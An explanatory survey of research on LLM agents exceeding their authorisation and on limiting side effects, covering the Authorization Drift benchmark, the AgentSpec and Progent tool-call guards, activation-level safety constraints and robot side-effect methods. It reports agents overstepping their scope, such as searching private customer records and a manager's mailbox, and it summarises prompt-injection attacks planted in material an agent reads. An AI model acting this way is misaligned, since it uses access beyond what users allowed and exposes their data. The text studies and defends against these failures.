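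*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates of overstepping on 648 tasks that each offer a tempting but unnecessary shortcut. In one task, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The models that completed at least 90% of their runs overstepped in 43% to 61% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs, but did so without overstepping in only 40%.

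The shortcuts were usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models succeeded at least once without overstepping. The high rates of overstepping partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks, because their automated check accepted a task only if an agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B performed half of those trials and later had the highest rate in the benchmark, so the selection may have inflated its result in particular. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

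They also define the limits partly by implicit professional norms, so some of the failures involve limits that the user never stated. A clear prohibition might have prevented those failures.

Low rates of overstepping can be misleading too. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27%. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, its overstepping rate fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate among runs that stayed within bounds also fell, from 94% to 23%.

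Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping across their configurations. But three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation in completion rates that could have revealed one.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it had trouble staying within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

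### Rules that stop a call

A developer can put a separate program between the model and its tools. The program checks each proposed call against a set of rules and can block it even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing such rules. A rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check and a response. Their first example concerns a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob:

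1. The model proposes a transfer, which triggers the rule.
2. The program checks whether the recipient is a verified family member.
3. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead.
4. If he is someone else, such as a new employee with the same name, the program pauses and asks the user.
5. The program makes the transfer if the user agrees and cancels it otherwise.

AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies. If nobody has written a rule about transfers, the money goes to whichever Bob the model has chosen. Vague rules are hard to enforce because a developer has to turn them into conditions that a program can test. "Ask me about unusual payments" doesn't define "unusual", and "ask me unless the recipient is family" requires a reliable list of relatives and a way to tell one Bob from another.

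Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent or trigger a preset action. It can also prompt the model to reconsider, but then the limit again depends partly on the model's judgement.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default, blocking any tool call that matches no rule. This resembles treating unknown features as locked. The rules specify permitted tools and arguments, and they can also explicitly prohibit calls.

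Since different tasks need different permissions, a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week" says:

| What the agent knows | Proposed permissions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that email only | These become the initial rules |
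| The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service | Also read recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | The change needs approval |
| The user's own Slack name | Send Slack messages only to that name | The change takes effect automatically |

If the model then tries to email the inbox to an outside address, the program blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

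To decide whether a change needs approval, Progent compares the calls that the old and new rules allow. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A change is safe to apply automatically only if the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. A change that removes one permission and adds another would therefore need approval. In one test by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of changes added permissions.

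Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first set of rules is right. If the language model that drafts the rules takes Emily's request for suggestions as permission to delete emails, Progent will allow the deletions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks and mistaken approvals can give an agent more access than it needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly describes writing rules by hand as error-prone and notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

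### What the checks prevented

The main results for the two systems measure different things, so the rows below do not rank them:

| Test | What the researchers measured | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks | Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent on ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent | Attacks that succeeded | 70.3% | 3.9% |
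| AgentSpec on a simulated household robot | Tasks completed that break or drop something | 78.6% | 0% |
| AgentSpec on the same robot | Safe tasks completed | 58.6% | 54.3% |

Progent's agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, the system automatically approved every request for more permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates came from the rules the language model wrote, not from the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, the attack rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

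The attacks were instructions planted in material the agent read, so the tests do not measure how well Progent would prevent an agent from deleting emails on its own initiative. Rules that allowed only reading would block this too.

For AgentSpec's household tests, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet. This protects a laptop without anyone having to list it as off-limits, but it also stops the robot from watering a new houseplant that isn't on the list.

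AgentSpec's coding test had 30 prompts in each of 25 risk categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the programs that were not flagged, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the risky code it was asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one in six warnings was a false alarm.

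Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robot, 95.56% of the tasks its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The paper's summary table lists 95.56% as the share of hazards caught, which overstates the rules' coverage.

### Constraints inside the model

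A rule on tool calls does not stop a model from writing harmful text, and many kinds of harmful text are hard to describe in a rule. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead learn limits from texts labelled safe or unsafe. They treat writing as a constrained MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word).

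As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues train a small encoder that converts the activations from one layer into a list of features f. They then learn several limits of the form

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where φₖ is a list of weights and ξₖ is a threshold. A text counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit. Together, the limits enclose a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and Chen and colleagues call their method SaP, short for Safety Polytope.

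During training, a safe text adds max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ) to the loss for every limit, where κ is a safety margin. An unsafe text adds max(0, κ − φₖ · f + ξₖ) for one limit that the algorithm assigns to it. Suppose a limit has a threshold ξₖ of 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. A safe text with a score φₖ · f of 0.3 adds nothing. An unsafe text assigned to that limit with a score of 0.45 is below the threshold and adds 0.15, so training pushes its score up or the threshold down.

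When a user asks for a reply containing fabricated information, the system works as follows:

1. The model processes the text so far up to the chosen layer.
2. The encoder computes the features, and the system compares them with every limit.
3. If the features satisfy all the limits, the activations stay as they are. Otherwise, the system looks for the smallest change that would satisfy them.
4. The model completes the remaining layers with the new activations and writes the next token.
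5. The process repeats until the reply is finished.

The search in step 3 is approximate and takes only a few steps in the experiments, so the limits are not strictly hard constraints. The system also learns the limits from activations at the end of each training text but applies them to unfinished replies, where they may fit less well.

A mark is missing here when the training data has no unsafe examples of a certain kind. The system then has no basis for changing such text unless it resembles something in the data. Marks are vague when the labels are inconsistent, which can put a limit in the wrong place. Training determines which objection each limit covers. Chen and colleagues found that different limits came to specialise in different kinds of unsafe text, which makes them easier to interpret than a single verdict.

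The experiments used Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, all small models by current standards. The polytope classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly. An ordinary neural network of similar size was more accurate on all three models, by two to six percentage points. Steering with the polytope reduced the success of nine kinds of attack more than most other defences did. It also preserved the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

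*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat sides are best for the safe region. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations so that only a few features are active at a time. The learned boundary converged to two planes, which suggests that a few flat sides may be enough to separate the categories of text in that test.

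Both papers deal with harmful text, not with permission to change a particular file or database. The command to delete a database can be identical whether the user has approved or forbidden the deletion, so a limit learned from the command alone could not separate the two cases. Learning the limit would require labelled examples that include the user's instructions, and the limit would still have to work for a database that wasn't in those examples. A developer can protect that database with a single rule or by giving the agent read-only access.

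## What incomplete feedback leaves unprotected

One rule can protect a database, but only if someone thinks to write it. A coverage gap is a harmful change or state that no mark or label given so far rules out. It helps to sort gaps by cause, because a remedy for one kind often does nothing for another. All five kinds can occur in the switch room:

| Cause of the gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned a feature | The user marks the carpet but forgets that box 1 holds glassware |
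| Nobody labelled a state | The user has judged hundreds of situations, none of them near the glass shelf |
| The agent can't represent a feature | The robot's state includes its location but not what covers the floor |
| The harm builds up or comes later | One muddy track is fine, but ten in a day are not |
| The harm falls on someone who gave no feedback | The robot leaves a box in front of a neighbour's door |

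### Features nobody mentioned

A robot needs a default for unmarked features. Suppose one unmarked feature in ten is really locked, and the user's view of each feature is independent of the others. If the robot treats them all as free, a route that changes n of them is acceptable with probability 0.9ⁿ:

| Unmarked features changed | Chance that the route is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
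| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

A route that changes five features changes an average of 0.5 locked features. If changing a locked feature harms the user by h and completing the task is worth g, the robot should take the route only if h is less than 2g.

Treating every unmarked feature as locked avoids this harm, but it may leave the robot with no route. Suppose three routes lead to the switch, and each changes a different set of five unmarked features. The cautious robot stays where it is, although there is a 93% chance that the user would accept at least one of the routes (1 − 0.41³). It could instead ask about one feature at a time and drop a route at the first no. It would need about 6.5 questions on average to find an acceptable route or rule out all three.

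The result depends heavily on the features being independent. If the five features on a route are five boxes and the user feels the same way about all of them, the route is acceptable 90% of the time instead of 59%. The one-in-ten figure is also hard to estimate, because the features people leave unmarked aren't random. A user may not mention that the fish tank has to stay plugged in, because no guest has ever unplugged it.

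Records of past accidents can remind people of hazards they might forget to mark. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public repository of incidents that gives the setting, the date and a description of each side effect. A user could read about similar incidents before deciding what to mark, though this won't help with a hazard that exists only in their home.

### Penalising changes without marks

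Another approach is to discourage changes in general, so that nobody has to list them. In the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, the robot receives an extra reward for remaining able to do other things later. In a world without chance, the extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) γ^Nᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to reach that goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal and use the highest β that still lets the robot finish its current task.

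Suppose the robot breaks a vase that nobody mentioned. Half of all possible goal states have an intact vase, and the robot can no longer reach any of them. If all goals were equally valuable before, it loses half of the extra reward. If it dirties a carpet that it could clean in three steps, the goals with a clean carpet only take longer to reach. With γ at 0.95, those goals lose 14% of their value, so the robot loses about 7% of the extra reward.

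An older method rewards the robot only for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when the task is to make an omelette, this method gives the same reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, because neither is reversible. The future-task method treats the fire as worse because it rules out many more goals. In their small simulated worlds, this method avoided side effects better than penalising irreversible actions did.

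A penalty based on how many goals the robot can still reach is a poor guide to what people value. Damaging a vase carries the same penalty as damaging a paper cup if the robot can't mend either. The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note about the related relative-reachability method. A designer could combine a general penalty with human feedback by applying the penalty to whatever nobody mentioned and exempting the features that the user has said the robot may change.

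### Clues in the room

A robot may be able to infer some of people's preferences from the state in which it finds a room. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method for doing this by Shah and colleagues (2019), which assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

For example, suppose a vase has stood in a busy hallway for 30 days. If people took no care to avoid it, it would have a 10% chance of breaking each day, and if they took care, the chance would be 1%. The vase would survive the month 4% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. A robot that began with even odds and found the vase intact could be about 95% confident that people were taking care. (These probabilities are invented.)

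The robot could learn almost nothing from an intact vase on a high shelf, because the vase would probably have survived whether or not the owner cared about it. The same is true of a vase that arrived this morning. A dirty carpet is ambiguous, since the owner may not mind the dirt or may not have had time to clean it. This kind of inference therefore works best for fragile things that people have had many chances to disturb.

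### States nobody labelled

Suppose a user labels 300 randomly chosen states and finds no unsafe ones. If a share p of all states were unsafe, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the user can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of states are unsafe.

Even a small share of unsafe states is a risk because a robot visits many states. If 1% are unsafe and each step is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that chance down to 5% with the same confidence, the user would need about 5,800 labels, all of them safe.

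A robot's steps aren't independent, because it moves between similar states. If it always spends ten steps at a time in unsafe states, a 1% share of unsafe steps means that at most one 100-step run in ten includes any. The total unsafe time is the same as with independent steps, but it falls in fewer runs.

More seriously, the bound applies only to the mix of states from which the user's sample came. If 0.5% of those states were beside a shelf of glassware, 300 random labels would have a 22% chance of including none of them. If the robot then found a shortcut past the shelf and spent a fifth of its time there, 40 times as much as before, the 1% bound would rise to 40%, which is too loose to be useful.

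In general, the bound must be multiplied by the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state and how often the sampling picked it. If the new policy visits states that the sampling could never have picked, there is no bound. The user could label a fresh sample after each policy change, but that would take another 300 labels each time.

The form of feedback also affects which states get labels. Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped where the queries fell in their driving task, using 7,000 queries for each kind of human feedback and 100 trials for each kind of exploration. Random queries and approval covered more of the state space because they sampled states at random, which helped them perform better. Corrections and demonstrations follow whole routes, so many of their samples come from neighbouring states.

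Exploration had the narrowest coverage and probably reached only the area around the car's original route. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this is often enough, because the car has to pass through those states to do its task. That works if the new route stays close to the old one. On a long detour, the car would rely on predictions for roads where it had received no feedback.

The broad coverage took about four queries per state, since the driving task has at most 1,800 states. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, also analysed how biases in different types of feedback affect which of an agent's errors are discovered.

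### Features the agent can't represent

More labels don't help if the agent's features don't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing features from their two tasks. In the box-pushing task, they removed the surface type, so the robot's penalty model used only whether it was pushing the box. In the driving task, they removed puddles and pedestrians, so the model used only the car's speed. In both tasks, the agent learned less well and was less able to reduce side effects.

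Suppose 10% of the labels for pushing come from a rug with a penalty of 10, another 10% come from a doormat with a penalty of 5, and the rest come from bare floor with no penalty. If the model's only input is "pushing", its best prediction for every push is the average penalty, 1.5. A 12-step route over the rug then has a predicted penalty of 18, while a 16-step route around it has 24. The robot therefore learns to prefer the harmful route, and further labels will only make its estimate of the average more precise.

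The car can learn that driving fast sometimes does harm, but not where, so it has as much reason to slow down on a dry, empty road as beside a pedestrian. If the user allows only a little extra travel time, the car may waste it by slowing down where it doesn't need to.

Designers often leave features out of a model to keep planning manageable. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies side effects caused by such simplification and proposes planning with a portfolio of reduced models instead of one.

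### Detecting blind spots

Contradictory feedback can be a sign of a missing feature. If a person disapproves of pushing the box on Monday and approves on Tuesday, and the robot's description of the two situations is identical, then either the person was inconsistent or the description lacks something. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) uses feedback of this kind to predict the blind spots of agents trained in a simulator whose state leaves out features that matter in the real world.

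A blind-spot model can use only the features the agent has. In the box-pushing example, a fifth of all pushes cause a side effect. If the robot sees only whether it is pushing, the model gives every push the same 20% risk. A robot that asks for help when the risk is above 10% would ask before every push, and one that asks when it is above 30% would never ask. If the state also includes location, the model can learn which squares cause complaints, but its predictions will be wrong as soon as someone moves the rug.

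In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues also try to identify what is missing. Their method has two steps:

1. It learns to imitate human demonstrations and looks for features that matter to the person's choices but are absent from the agent's state.
2. It compares the person's actions with the agent's, treats disagreements as noisy signs of a blind spot, and trains a model to predict where they occur.

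The system then passes control between the agent and the person. This avoided dangerous errors in two test domains. Passing control to a person isn't always safer, because people have blind spots too, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues take this into account.

The first step needs to be given a list of candidate features. If a person walks around a rug that the system's cameras are too coarse to show, the system can learn that the person took a detour but not why. Blind-spot detection also needs feedback on the situations where the blind spots occur. If nobody has watched the robot push a box over a rug, there are no conflicting labels to detect.

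Designers who already suspect that a particular feature is missing can check for it with pairs of scenes that differ only in that feature, as Mootz and colleagues did. This check doesn't reveal missing features that nobody has thought to vary.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

If the robot can't learn about the rug, its owner can cover the rug or move it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turn this into a procedure:

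1. The robot plans its task and shows the user some sample routes.
2. The user estimates the harm on those routes. If it is more than they will tolerate, they choose a change to the room.
3. The robot plans again for the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within the allowed slack, the user undoes the change and tries another.
4. The process repeats until the harm is tolerable or no remaining change is worth its cost.

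The user picks the change ω with the highest utility:

U(ω) = (penalty before the change − penalty after it) − cost of the change

In the box-pushing experiments, pushing a box over the rug had a penalty of 5. A protective sheet cost 0.2 per unit of rug area, and removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit. For a rug of ten units, a sheet that prevents the damage has a utility of 5 − 2 = 3, while removing the rug has a utility of 5 − 4 = 1, so the user should buy the sheet.

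Leaving the rug out of the robot's state is an advantage here, because covering the rug then doesn't change the robot's plan or how long it takes to finish. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such changes policy-preserving. They also distinguish changes that work for only one plan from changes that work for all the robot's acceptable plans. Moving the rug out of the way helps until the robot takes another route, but a sheet protects the rug wherever the robot goes.

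In simulation, the user never needed to see more than five sample routes to choose a change that prevented the damage, even when every route originally crossed the rug. So shaping also handles side effects that the robot couldn't avoid by replanning. A robot that learned from 500 items of feedback did worse, but the comparison favoured shaping because this robot had no slack and couldn't take a longer route even if it learned where the harm was.

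In the driving task, testing every available change eliminated the side effects after the designer had seen ten sample routes. Testing only four changes reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

Shaping addresses a harm only after someone has noticed it, and it can create new ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes may interfere with the robot's later tasks or cause new side effects, and that even temporary changes may affect other agents. For example, someone could trip on a loose sheet on the floor.

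Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people whether they would make such changes. They analysed 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car, all collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor in the car. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. This is about 48% of all respondents asked about the robot and 57% of all those asked about the car. The questions were hypothetical, so the share who would actually buy them may be lower.

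### Harm that builds up

Suppose a passenger tolerates three splashes on a trip but objects to a fourth, and the car's state doesn't record how many there have been. A penalty model then can't distinguish the fourth splash from the first three, so it has to give them all the same penalty. A penalty of zero doesn't discourage the fourth splash, while anything higher also discourages the three the passenger would accept.

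Such side effects are called non-Markovian because their severity depends on the whole run, not just on the present state and action. One remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. *Rewarding Behaviors* shows how to do this for rewards that depend on the past, so that ordinary planning methods work again. For the splashes, a counter with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more" would be enough, but it would multiply the number of states by five. The designer would also have to know in advance that splashes were worth counting.

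Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, learn what to remember from labelled runs. A finite-state controller is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them, and the current node acts as a summary of the run so far. The controller classifies a run like this:

1. After each action, the system describes what happened in a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car was driving fast, whether it was in a puddle and whether pedestrians were nearby.
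2. Given these facts and its current node, the controller moves to another node with some probability.
3. At the end of the run, the last node and the last set of facts determine the probability that the side effect was mild, severe or absent.

The training data contain the facts and the final label for each run, but not the nodes. The system therefore uses expectation-maximisation, a method for learning with hidden variables. It estimates which nodes the controller probably passed through in each run, adjusts the transition probabilities to fit, and repeats.

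To plan, the robot treats the controller's node as an extra part of the state, so eight nodes multiply the number of states by eight. The linear program is similar to the earlier one, with an occupancy measure y(u, s, a) for each node u, state s and action a. It adds limits on how often each category of side effect may occur and on how much task reward the robot may lose.

The limit on side effects discounts later events, which matters if the limit is above zero. Srivastava and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a run that ends after 70 steps counts about half as much as one that ends immediately. A limit of 10% would therefore allow side effects in about 20% of 70-step runs.

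### How well the controllers worked

The researchers first tested whether the controllers could classify new runs. In the box-pushing task, a side effect counted as mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. After 75 training runs, a four-node controller classified 67% of new runs correctly, and an eight-node controller classified 91% correctly. In the driving task, a seven-node controller reached 89% after 300 training runs.

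They then used the controllers for planning. The table shows how often side effects occurred when neither mild nor severe ones were allowed:

| Task | Original plan | Plan with the controller, 15% slack | Plan with the controller, 20% or 25% slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | Mild 2%, severe 95% | No plan found | None |
| Driving | Severe 100% | None | None |

The classification results are better evidence of memory than the planning results. In the box-pushing task, a ban on both categories barely allows the robot to dirty the rug at all, and a rule without memory could express that. In the driving task, the original plan caused only severe side effects, which came from driving fast through puddles near pedestrians. Each is a single event that the car can detect when it happens.

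Srivastava and colleagues compared their plans with the earlier method that ranks the task above the side effects. That method failed even with a perfect model of ordinary side effects. They attribute much of this failure to its rule for dividing the slack among states, which forbids detours. In one test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box at a loss of 5, exactly the total slack. But the rule allowed a loss of only 0.05 in any one state, so the robot never wrapped the box. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from remembering the past.

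The method also needs a designer to supply the yes-or-no facts. A controller can remember how often a car passed pedestrians only if the car can detect them, so the method doesn't solve the problem of missing features. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) uses neural networks to address similar side effects and can handle continuous states and actions, which Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

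### Harm that comes later

Both methods assume that whoever labels a run can see the harm by the time the run ends. If the robot leaves the door open and the cat escapes an hour later, the run will get a safe label. The labeler can correct it later, but only if they connect the missing cat with the robot.

A robot with an accurate model of the world can predict delayed effects itself, but how it compares its actions with doing nothing still matters. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

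One kind of penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If opening a door will lead to a broken vase, the agent predicts this and receives a penalty for opening it. Once the door is open, however, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no reason to prevent the damage.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that case the door would have stayed closed and the vase would have survived, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. But in their earlier experiments, the same comparison led agents to put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, because the vase would have broken if they had done nothing.

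### People who gave no feedback

People who give feedback usually report what bothers them. In a survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 77% of respondents would tolerate a household robot that sprayed water on a wall while cleaning. About 88% would tolerate a self-driving car that drove fast through potholes and gave them a bumpy ride, and 57% would tolerate one that braked hard at stop signs. About half said such side effects wouldn't affect their trust in the system. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problem didn't improve over time.

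In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a talk on the same study, Saisubramanian (2021) added that people were generally willing to accept a less efficient system, such as a car that takes a longer route to avoid bumps. These results support giving a robot some slack. But the survey covered people's own discomfort as passengers and damage to a wall in the home, so we can't infer from it how a driver behind the car would feel about the sudden braking, or how a pedestrian would feel about being soaked.

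A general penalty on change gives these people only partial protection. Suppose the robot leaves a box in front of a neighbour who uses a wheelchair, which stops the neighbour from leaving home. The robot could move the box again in three steps, so it loses very little of its own ability to do future tasks.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of methods that consider only the agent's own future abilities. Their agents also consider the future welfare and abilities of others. The others can include people, other agents and natural systems such as waterways. The designer can give different individuals or groups different weights.

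With the invented values for the switch room, the box 1 route is worth −8 and the door route −11. Suppose the box 1 route leaves the box in a neighbour's way, and the neighbour loses 7 points. If the robot gives this loss a weight of 0.5, the box 1 route is worth −11.5, so the robot takes the door route instead. With a weight of 0.4, the box 1 route is worth −10.8, so the robot still takes it. The neighbour doesn't have to mark anything, but someone still has to choose the weight and estimate the loss.

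*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) estimates such losses without knowing what others want, by projecting some of the agent's own rewards onto them. This may work for harms that the agent and the other person share, such as a collision, but it works less well when different things harm them. For example, a robot that loses nothing by vacuuming at three in the morning has no reward to project onto a neighbour who is trying to sleep.
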